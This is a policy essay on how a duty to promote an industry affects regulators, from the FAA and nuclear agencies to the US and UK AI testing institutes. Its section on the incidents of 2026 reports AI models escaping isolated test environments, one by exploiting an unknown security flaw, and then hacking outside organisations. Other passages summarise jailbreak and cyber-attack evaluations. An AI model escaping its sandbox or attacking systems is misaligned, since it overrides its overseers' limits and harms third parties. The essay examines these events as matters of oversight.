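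The MAX shows that a regulator can leave a dangerous product in use more than twenty years after losing most of its duty to promote. Other explanations fit at least part of what happened. Just over three weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law pressing the FAA to let manufacturers do more of the certification of their own aircraft. The FAA already relied heavily on Boeing employees for this work, partly because it had too few experts of its own. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The deception helps explain why the FAA approved the aircraft, but not why it left the aircraft flying in December 2018, when it already knew about the software.

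The 1996 reform may still have helped. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a US passenger airline, although better equipment, training and reporting of near misses probably explain most of that record. Nobody knows how the FAA would have treated the MAX if Congress had left the old wording in place.

### How to attribute a failure

To test whether a promotion mandate caused a particular failure, an investigator can make three comparisons, each of which partly makes up for the weaknesses of the others. It helps to start with a dated list of what officials knew, said and did before the harm became obvious, because warnings look much clearer in hindsight.

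**1. An investigator can compare the same office before and after its mandate changed.** This holds many things constant, such as the technology and much of the staff. But governments usually change a mandate after a disaster, when budgets and public attention change too. Accidents are also too rare to be a good measure. If an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and they happen at random, the chance of ten years without one is about 37 per cent even if the reform did nothing. Routine decisions are more frequent, so it is better to count how often the office refused a permit, how long it took to act on a warning and how often managers overruled the safety staff. It also helps to study periods when the mandate stayed the same but the politics changed, as Carrigan did with the offshore regulator.

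**2. Another test is to compare officials who had the duty with officials who did not.** Both groups should have faced the same danger with similar evidence. Foreign regulators had no American manufacturer to protect, and several acted before the FAA did after the second MAX crash. This fits the view that the FAA was too close to the industry. But the same regulators had let the MAX fly after the first crash, which suggests that honest error played a larger part at that stage, although they had not seen the FAA's projection of 15 crashes. The offshore case offers another comparison. After the reorganisation of 1982 and 1983, a different bureau leased and regulated most federal drilling on land, while the Minerals Management Service collected the revenue from it. If collecting revenue made regulators lenient, inspections should have been stricter on land than at sea. Differences between the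 two kinds of drilling would complicate this comparison, but it would still test the claim more directly than the history of a single agency.

**3. Comparing private records with public statements.** If officials were as confident in private as in public, they were probably sincere, though they may still have been careless. If they had doubts they didn't share with the public, honest error doesn't fully explain their statements, and the reasons they gave one another are the best evidence of their motives. A memo about exports or programme delays points to promotion, one about what the minister wants points to political pressure, and one about a missing budget points to a lack of money. The public did not see the FAA's projection until December 2019, when a committee of the House of Representatives released it, a year after the analysts had written it and nine months after the second crash.

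Private records often contain more than one reason for a decision, as they did when Britain's agriculture minister refused to pay for destroying cattle with BSE. The investigator then has to ask whether officials would have made the same decision without the promotional reason. If so, removing the duty to promote would not have prevented the failure.

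## Applying the checks to officials responsible for AI

Hardly any private records of how officials reason about AI have been released yet. Outsiders can still examine what duties governments have given their AI bodies, what the officials in charge say about the risks, and which test results they publish.

### The American testing centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes its new duties. CAISI would test AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,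 and chemical weapons". It would also be the industry's main contact in the government and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

CAISI therefore had a mandate to promote AI but only weak oversight powers, since it could test a model but not stop a company from releasing it. Its two jobs could still conflict. If CAISI published a finding that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could use it to argue for the rules that CAISI was supposed to resist.

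The word "demonstrable" also builds a standard of evidence into the mandate. A strict reading would keep the centre from addressing any risk that nobody had yet demonstrated, including new harms at their earliest stage. The staff do not seem to read it that strictly. NIST has since listed guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents while companies train and test their models.

Lutnick said in June 2025 that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He treated regulation as the harm, as Libby did in his 1955 remark about reactors. Lutnick also had a legal reason to think this way, because federal law requires the Commerce Department to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce.

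The centre's written duties have barely changed since then, but its leadership and reporting line have:

- **April 2026.** The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this down partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, the AI company where Burns had worked. Chris Fall replaced him. Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
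- **June 2026.** The White House told the centre to stop publishing its reports on advanced models, citing national security, according to Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*.
- **July 2026.** Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head as well, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop.
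- **October 2026.** The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) took this from The Information, a news website, which also reported Lutnick's April invitation.
- **November 2026.** Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

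By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's CAISSI page lists the centre's duties in nearly the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". So if the centre behaved differently in 2026, its mandate to promote the technology can't explain the change on its own. Pressure from politicians is a better explanation, as it was in Carrigan's account of the offshore regulator.

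Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre influence and money, both of which would help it. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

### AI bodies in other countries

Other governments have also kept promotion and oversight close together.

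| Body | Where it sits | Promotion | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | Commerce Department | Resists foreign regulation and helps industry write standards | None; companies volunteer for tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department promotes AI for economic growth | None of its own; companies volunteer for tests |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supports European AI companies and the use of AI | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
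| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | A ministry in its own right | Plans the growth of the AI industry | Can investigate companies and fine them |
| Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters | The cabinet, under the prime minister | Carries out a 2025 law written mainly to promote AI | The government can investigate and advise but not fine |

South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a large developer. The EU, by contrast, can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

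Officials responsible for AI therefore usually have a dual mandate, so the mandate alone can't explain why officials in different countries describe the risks differently. The American and British institutes make the best comparison. Each institute tests models and sits within a department that wants the industry to grow, and neither can block a release.

### What the centre publishes about Chinese and American models

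In September 2025 CAISI published its first big comparison of Chinese and American models, covering three from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lutnick said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* includes both his statement and the findings, so readers can easily check whether he dropped any caveats.

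He had good evidence on security. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. How the models compare on ability depends on which American model and which test one picks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, included these scores, in per cent. GPT-5 was one of OpenAI's best models at the time, and gpt-oss was an OpenAI model that anyone could download.

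| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |

"Trailing far behind" is fair for hacking but overstates the gap in general knowledge, where DeepSeek and GPT-5 were less than one point apart. DeepSeek's model also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests in the full set. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a business that wanted to run its own model would have cared more about the comparison with gpt-oss than about the one Lutnick chose.

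CAISI's staff have been more even-handed than the secretary. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), they said they had committed to their overall set of tests in advance, which prevents anyone from choosing tests to favour a particular model. They put the model about eight months behind the best American ones, but also reported that it was cheaper to run than its closest American rival on five of seven tests. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), they found that another Chinese model seemed harder to hijack than its Chinese competitors. An office skewing its results to help American companies would probably have left these findings out.

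The double standard is in what the centre publishes. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models. But all the assessments of particular models that NIST lists from after the 2025 renaming are of Chinese models. In late 2024, under its old name, the centre had tested American models jointly with its British counterpart and published the results.

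American models now appear mostly for comparison. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The "most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished six and seven times out of ten.

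The models that posed the greater hacking danger in this test were American, and the institutes did not name them. The institutes had switched off those models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and pointed out that the public versions have them on. That caveat is fair, but a reader would also want to know how easily someone could get around the safeguards. The institutes did say that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks.

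The centre could reasonably treat the two countries' models differently. American developers volunteer their models for testing, often with weaker safeguards, and might stop if the centre published what it found. A published evaluation can also show attackers what to try. The centre doesn't need permission to test a Chinese model that is free to download, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

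One way to separate these reasons from favouritism is to look at American models that are also free to download, such as gpt-oss. The centre can test those without the developer's cooperation, and attackers can already study them freely. The centre did test gpt-oss, but only to compare it with Chinese models, and NIST lists no separate assessment of it. The Action Plan can explain this omission but confidentiality can't, so the double standard comes from a political instruction rather than the testers' choice.

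The missing assessments matter because developers tend to make their own models look good. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 model about two months behind the best American ones, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. Independent groups such as Epoch AI and METR also test American models, but NIST lists no similar check by CAISI of an American company's figures.

The June 2026 order to stop publishing is harder to interpret. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios at the end of that month to let the centre resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre published two assessments of Chinese models in July and later one of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It has also asked for comments on draft testing guidance. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it said in November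 that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

However, the centre has stopped publishing its measurements of how often Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). An official trying to make American AI look good would have had reason to keep publishing these results. Khanna connected the gap to the lack of a permanent director, which seems at least as likely an explanation as a deliberate decision to withhold them.

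### What officials said in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject and told reporters that "they're bringing up things that won't happen". He said "we can put guardrails" but gave no details, and added that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 14 September he called the concerns a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026).

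Trump was speaking as president, and promoting AI was part of the job. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires the President to run a programme whose first purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI research and development. Trump had also openly made American leadership in AI a goal of his government, so there is no need to look for a hidden motive.

He combined two of the nuclear officials' descriptions by naming a foreign rival as the real danger and talking about the critics' motives. Neither bears on how large the risk is. The phrase "things that won't happen" does, but it is a flat prediction for which he offered no evidence. He also never said which things he meant, so it is hard to prove him wrong.

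Trump undercut his own use of the word "hoax". The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported him saying that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and that he was the only "guardrail" AI needed. The concern was not entirely made up if there was something bad to stop.

The burden of proof fell on the people who wanted a change. Trump would leave AI "exactly where it is", a phrase quoted in Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). Under his Executive Order 14409, the government can review frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) before their release, but developers take part voluntarily, so a company releases its model unless someone in the White House objects. In August, five Democratic senators complained that nobody outside the administration could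 tell what standard it used to judge a model's risk to national security. The Office of Senator Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) cites the administration's erratic responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Having the president as the only guardrail makes this worse, because developers cannot know his threshold in advance and critics cannot check whether he applied it evenly.

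None of this shows that Trump was wrong about the policy, because someone can dismiss a danger carelessly and still be right that slowing down would be a mistake.

Two days later, David Sacks, a technology investor, described the panic about AI as a political ploy by major players and suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon's resignation had set off the new calls for reform.

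Sacks joined the White House in 2025 as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In March 2026 he left that post and became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Neither job made him responsible for overseeing AI companies. In 2025 the White House gave him an ethics waiver to work on AI policy while he still held some investments in the industry. This private interest is a reason to examine his argument more closely, but it doesn't refute the argument, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute Amodei's.

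Whether AI models can escape from their developers' control depends on the models, even if Anthropic had planned Coxon's resignation. Sacks may have been right about the resignation, and this argument doesn't settle whether he was.

Sacks's position as co-chair matters more than his remark because, according to ABC News, Trump has asked the same council for a report on the risks of AI. If Sacks is still co-chair when the council reports, readers should check whether the scientists left anything out because they thought it had no chance of being accepted. Readers of the Southwood group's report missed such an omission in 1989.

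Others in the administration were more careful. Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House's National Economic Council, responded to Amodei by saying he expected officials in charge of cyber and science policy to meet that week about next steps. He didn't call the concern invented, although his job advising on the economy also gave him a reason to defend the industry. But he promised only meetings, which is easy to do, and gave no view of the risk.

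Chris Fall was more specific in May, while he still ran CAISI. In a press release about the centre's new agreements with companies, he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI and its implications for national security. The statement also promoted his own office, but it did commit the government to a standard that outsiders can check. The centre has fallen short of that standard in what it publishes.

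Trump changed his tone in September when he asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. That request is hard to reconcile with calling the issue a hoax. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, so the evidence about whether they keep their promises will come from the companies themselves.

British officials have also had growth in mind. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, he said the change would help unleash AI and grow the economy. His department was responsible for both security and growth, and he said so. He narrowed the institute's scope to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and away from bias and free speech. This was a framing choice, since anyone harmed by a biased system would now have to complain elsewhere,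 but he did not claim that the remaining risks were small.

The institute's technical statements are a better guide to how it handles evidence. In the joint report on Kimi K3, the British and American testers called their findings "preliminary" and said that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberately planted attack route. They concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Ministers in the BSE crisis had access to similar caveats and left them out, whereas the published Kimi K3 report kept its caveats, though this is evidence only of how a Chinese model was treated.

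### The best case for the officials

Trump's argument about China has more behind it than his wording suggests. CAISI estimates the American lead by treating models like students who sit the same exam. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ, each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then rescales the scores so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

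That lead in ability is big, but CAISI estimates it at only eight months, and other comparisons make it shorter. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December and about as good at hacking as one from February. If the United States stopped for half a year and China did not, most or all of the lead could disappear. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but called losing the lead a threat to national security, and an official could reasonably hold both opinions.

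The same figures limit the argument, however. A one-month safety review would use up an eighth of an eight-month lead, so the fear of losing to China is a much better objection to a long pause than to testing. Officials also weaken the argument when they say DeepSeek is far behind, as Lutnick did, because a larger lead gives the United States more time to be careful.

The second argument is that people have raised alarms about AI before. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known researchers, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The companies kept training them, and no catastrophe followed.

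Officials are entitled to trust forecasters less when their forecasts fail, but three and a half years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. The method behind the rule of three would exclude only a risk above about 57 per cent a year, even assuming that the models of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2023. The 2026 models can do far more, so the earlier years count for less.

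Sacks's complaint about "major players" points to a third argument, that big companies can profit from regulation. If a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $50 million loses 20 per cent. The large company might welcome the rule because it drives out competitors. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the government's testing centre more money and support, and a sceptic could see self-interest in that request.

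This is a good reason to examine how a rule treats small companies, such as whether it exempts developers who spend little on training. It is a weaker reason to dismiss Amodei's call in September, because he asked for the leading companies to slow down, including his own. A slowdown could still help whichever company is ahead if it kept the others from catching up, but it would also delay the products those companies are spending heavily to build.

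### The incidents of 2026

Some of the things Trump said wouldn't happen had already happened when he spoke. According to a letter of 10 August to Speaker Johnson from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in the preceding weeks that models they were testing had hacked other organisations. OpenAI had meant to test its model without internet access, but the model reportedly found a security flaw that nobody knew about and used it to get out.

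The letter was meant to bring about hearings, which was a reason to make the events sound serious. But the companies themselves had disclosed the events, and the organisations that the models broke into could contradict their accounts. Sacks might reply that AI companies like to advertise how powerful their products are, but a company that admits it lost control of a model, and that the model broke into somebody else's computers, invites lawsuits and investigations.

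These incidents rule out "hoax" as a description of the whole concern. They don't show that a catastrophe is likely. A model that escapes from a test and attacks a few organisations is far less dangerous than one that nobody can stop, and the companies did find out what had happened. The incidents also don't show that a general slowdown is the right response, because better-sealed test environments might have prevented the break-ins at much lower cost.

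The summer's incidents should shift the burden of proof from critics to developers. Before the summer, an official could ask critics to show that a model would ever escape a test on its own. Developers are now better placed to show why the next model won't, because they own the models and hold the records of what went wrong. Trump's position in September left the burden with the critics.

Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that Kimi K3, a Chinese model the two institutes had tested in July, escaped from a testing environment in August. The escape supports the officials' point that a slowdown in the United States alone would leave part of the danger in place. But it counts against Trump's claim that winning the race would help with the risks, because Kimi K3 escaped while the United States was ahead.

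## Choosing where to place promotion and oversight

The American officials who tested Kimi K3 work in a department that is legally required to promote commerce, and by November 2026 the White House was reportedly directing some of their work. A government that wants its testers to report bad news freely can make them more independent of the people promoting the technology.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can overrule the safety staff | Who can undo the arrangement |
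|---|---|---|---|
| One agency with an internal wall | Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), 1961 to 1975 | Commissioners who also promote reactors | The commissioners |
| Two bureaus in one department | US offshore bureaus, 2011 to 2026 | A secretary who also leases the seabed | The secretary |
| Independent commission | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since 1975 | Commissioners responsible only for regulation | Congress |
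| Regulator under a different department | UK Food Standards Agency, since 2000 | Its own board and, in limited cases, health ministers | Parliament |
| Industry-funded body under public supervision | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers | A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission | Congress |

### One agency with an internal wall

The smallest change is to keep promotion and oversight in one agency but have the safety staff report directly to its leaders. The AEC did this in 1961, when it moved its licensing staff from the general manager's authority to that of the commissioners. The safety staff could still consult the AEC's laboratories, and the managers of the reactor programmes could no longer edit the safety staff's advice.

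The commissioners still had to promote reactors, however, and the AEC had left safety research in the part of the agency that promoted them. This let Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, move money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder reactor. When Congress later created a separate regulator, it gave the regulator its own research office.

Separating promotion from oversight within one agency works better if outsiders can see what passes between the two sides. In 1957 the staff of Congress's Joint Committee advised against a separate safety agency, mainly because it would struggle to recruit qualified people. Walker and Wellock describe the reforms Senator Anderson settled for instead. Congress made the panel of outside reactor experts permanent by law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked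 these changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided government insurance for reactor accidents. The commissioners could still ignore the panel's doubts, as they had with the reactor near Detroit, but they could no longer withhold those doubts from the state's governor.

A new leader can also change an agency's attitude without changing its structure. James Schlesinger, who took over the AEC in 1971, told industry that October not to expect the agency to fight industry's political and commercial battles, and said the agency's proper role was to be "a referee serving the public interest". Walker and Wellock judge the results mixed at best. Environmentalists liked the speech but kept fighting the AEC over reactor safety and waste. The next chairman could also have returned to the old approach.

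After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress again chose an internal wall, this time at the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates and supervises banks. The dispute over combining these jobs was similar to the one over promotion and oversight, though the jobs are not quite the same. Carrigan recounts a March 2010 hearing at which the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended the combination. Supporters argued that supervising banks gave the Federal Reserve information it needed to set rates and to lend in an emergency. Opponents pointed to the failure of large banks under its supervision, and feared that it might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes.

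Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman to take charge of it. For consumer protection, Congress gathered the work of several agencies into a new bureau, which sits inside the Federal Reserve but has its own head, whom the president appoints. So even within a single agency, oversight can be more or less separate from other work, depending largely on who appoints the person in charge of oversight.

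### Two bureaus in one department

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar broke up the Minerals Management Service. Revenue collection went to a new office in October 2010. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections. The bureaus had separate directors, so a manager responsible for selling leases no longer had authority over the inspectors. But both directors reported to the same assistant secretary, who reported to a secretary responsible for both energy production and safety.

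The split did not by itself make the inspectors effective. In 2016, GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the safety bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the disaster.

The division was also easy to reverse, because it rested on a secretary's order that another secretary could cancel. Salazar had asked Congress to put the new structure into law. Hogue records that the House of Representatives passed a bill in July 2010 that would have separated leasing, safety and revenue on federal land as well as at sea. A Senate bill would have required the secretary to remove conflicts of interest "to the maximum extent practicable", but neither bill became law.

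On 10 July 2026, Doug Burgum ordered the two bureaus merged into a new Marine Minerals Administration, as the Department of the Interior (2026) had announced in April. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, he argued that the bureaus had duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and were a burden to coordinate. These problems were probably real. But he also noted that the bureaus already shared offices in New Orleans, California and Alaska, which suggests that their staff could have worked together without a merger. He expected the new body to help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, so the inspectors now work for a bureau with an openly promotional purpose.

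Burgum kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. But Carrigan's history of the old service suggests that revenue collection had done little harm to safety, and that combining leasing with safety was the more likely source of trouble. The separation between leasing and safety, which the department has ended, was therefore probably the more important one.

Burgum also argued that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies, not the agency's structure. Investigators did find serious mistakes by the companies, but catching such mistakes is the regulator's job, and the presidential commission had also criticised the old service's incentive to promote drilling.

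Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety (Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). People who had investigated the regulator after the 2010 spill also warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August the new body's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton, the oilfield company that had cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well (Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). His move is a reason to look closely at decisions that affected the company, though it doesn't show that any decision went wrong.

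Nobody yet knows whether safety has suffered. Officials promise "no regulatory rollbacks" in the Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, and Burgum gave the new director nine months to set clear lines of authority for enforcement. According to the order, inspectors made about 12,000 visits a year to nearly 1,300 structures, or about nine visits to each. A sharp fall from that baseline, or in the penalties that followed inspections, would be an early warning, because it would take much longer to learn much from accidents.

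### An independent commission

Congress divided the AEC in 1974. Critics of nuclear power had long complained that the agency both promoted and regulated it, but some of the pressure for a split came from people who wanted more reactors. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the promotional work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 under five commissioners. The old worry about recruitment had faded, because the AEC had spent two decades building a regulatory staff that the NRC could take over.

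The main gain was that nobody responsible for developing reactors had the final say on safety. Walker and Wellock write that the NRC's judgment was "less susceptible to being overridden by developmental priorities". Congress also made the commissioners harder to control than ordinary officials. They serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and under the 1974 law a president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

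Staff who moved from the AEC to the NRC brought their habits with them. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Four years is a short time to change an organisation, especially one that kept most of its staff, but the finding shows that promotion can still influence a regulator's decisions after it has been removed from the regulator's mandate.

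Some of the NRC's failures before the accident had little to do with promotion. Walker and Wellock report that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. After the accident, the NRC created an office to study the records of working reactors and stationed at least two inspectors at every site, steps that an agency responsible for both promotion and oversight could also have taken.

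Committees can also be slow and leave nobody clearly in charge. Kemeny's commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power, particularly in emergencies.

Promotion can return to a regulator even when the law assigns it to another agency. A 2024 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The NRC now describes its work as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies". This still puts safety first, and a regulator must approve some projects to be useful. But politicians can count deployments, so the NRC may face the same pressure as an agency with a formal mandate to promote.

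In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had received no explanation. The NRC remained a separate agency, but separation protects commissioners only if presidents respect the limits on removing them.

### A regulator under a different department

Another way to separate oversight from promotion is to have the regulator answer to a minister with no reason to favour the industry. Britain did this with offshore oil after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, and with food after the BSE crisis. The Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, answers to Parliament through health ministers instead of the agriculture minister, and its main legal purpose is to protect consumers. It may also publish the advice it gives to ministers. If an agriculture minister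 again quoted the word "remote" without the warning that came with it, the agency could publish the full advice.

Ministers could weaken the Food Standards Agency without abolishing it, by giving part of its work to a department with other interests. In 2010 the government moved much of the responsibility for food labelling in England from the agency to the environment department, which had inherited responsibility for farming from the old agriculture ministry. In January 2013 Irish officials found horse meat in burgers that British supermarkets were selling as beef. Britain's National Audit Office concluded later that year that dividing the work had caused confusion about who was responsible.

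In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency, which had belonged to the economy ministry, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The law also restricts the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that they have less reason to please a future employer.

The new authority has been much stricter than the old one. In 2013 it issued new rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones. Companies had restarted only 15 of Japan's 33 usable reactors by January 2026, though local opposition and lawsuits caused some of the delay. From 2021 until the end of 2023, the authority barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor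 for the first time. It had required the owner of the reactor, Tsuruga 2, to rule out an active fault beneath it, and the owner could not.

The authority has been less successful at resisting changes in national policy. In 2023 the government decided to let reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time they had spent shut down. The authority accepted the change by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because he saw no new scientific reason for it. Since June 2025 the economy ministry has decided how long a reactor may run, while the authority checks whether an ageing reactor is still safe. The authority could reasonably regard the length of a reactor's life as a policy question, but the change also returned control over one of the main limits on nuclear power to the ministry that promotes it.

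In January 2026 the Chubu Electric Power Company admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant by a different method from the one it had described to the authority. Its choices could have made the expected shaking look weaker. The authority stopped its review of the plant, a firmer response than the old agency had given to TEPCO's tsunami estimates. But the authority had broadly accepted the earthquake estimate in 2023, and it learned of the problem from a whistleblower. Greater independence had made the authority more willing to act on bad news, but had not made the company's data much easier to check.

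Japan had an international duty to separate promotion from oversight long before Fukushima. Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member country to ensure "effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". It doesn't specify which ministry should house the regulator. Governments report on their own compliance and question one another's reports at regular meetings, but there is no penalty for a weak answer.

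The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which provides the convention's secretariat, sent a team of experts to Japan in 2007. They found the old safety agency "effectively independent" of the branch of the economy ministry that promoted nuclear power, though they suggested that the law could make this clearer. Five years later, the Diet's investigators blamed collusion for the Fukushima accident. The IAEA reviews whether national regulators are independent of promotion, but it also has a mandate to promote atomic energy. Its founding statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". That doesn't prove that its experts were lenient, since an organisation chart may have misled them.

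### An industry-funded body under public supervision

American stockbrokers pay for much of their own regulation. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. Nearly every firm that trades shares for the public must belong to it, so a firm cannot avoid its rules by resigning.

FINRA writes rules for its members, but most need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before they take effect. It inspects firms, tests brokers before they can work, and fines or bans those who break the rules. A firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules or remove its officers. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, although FINRA gets most of its money from industry fees.

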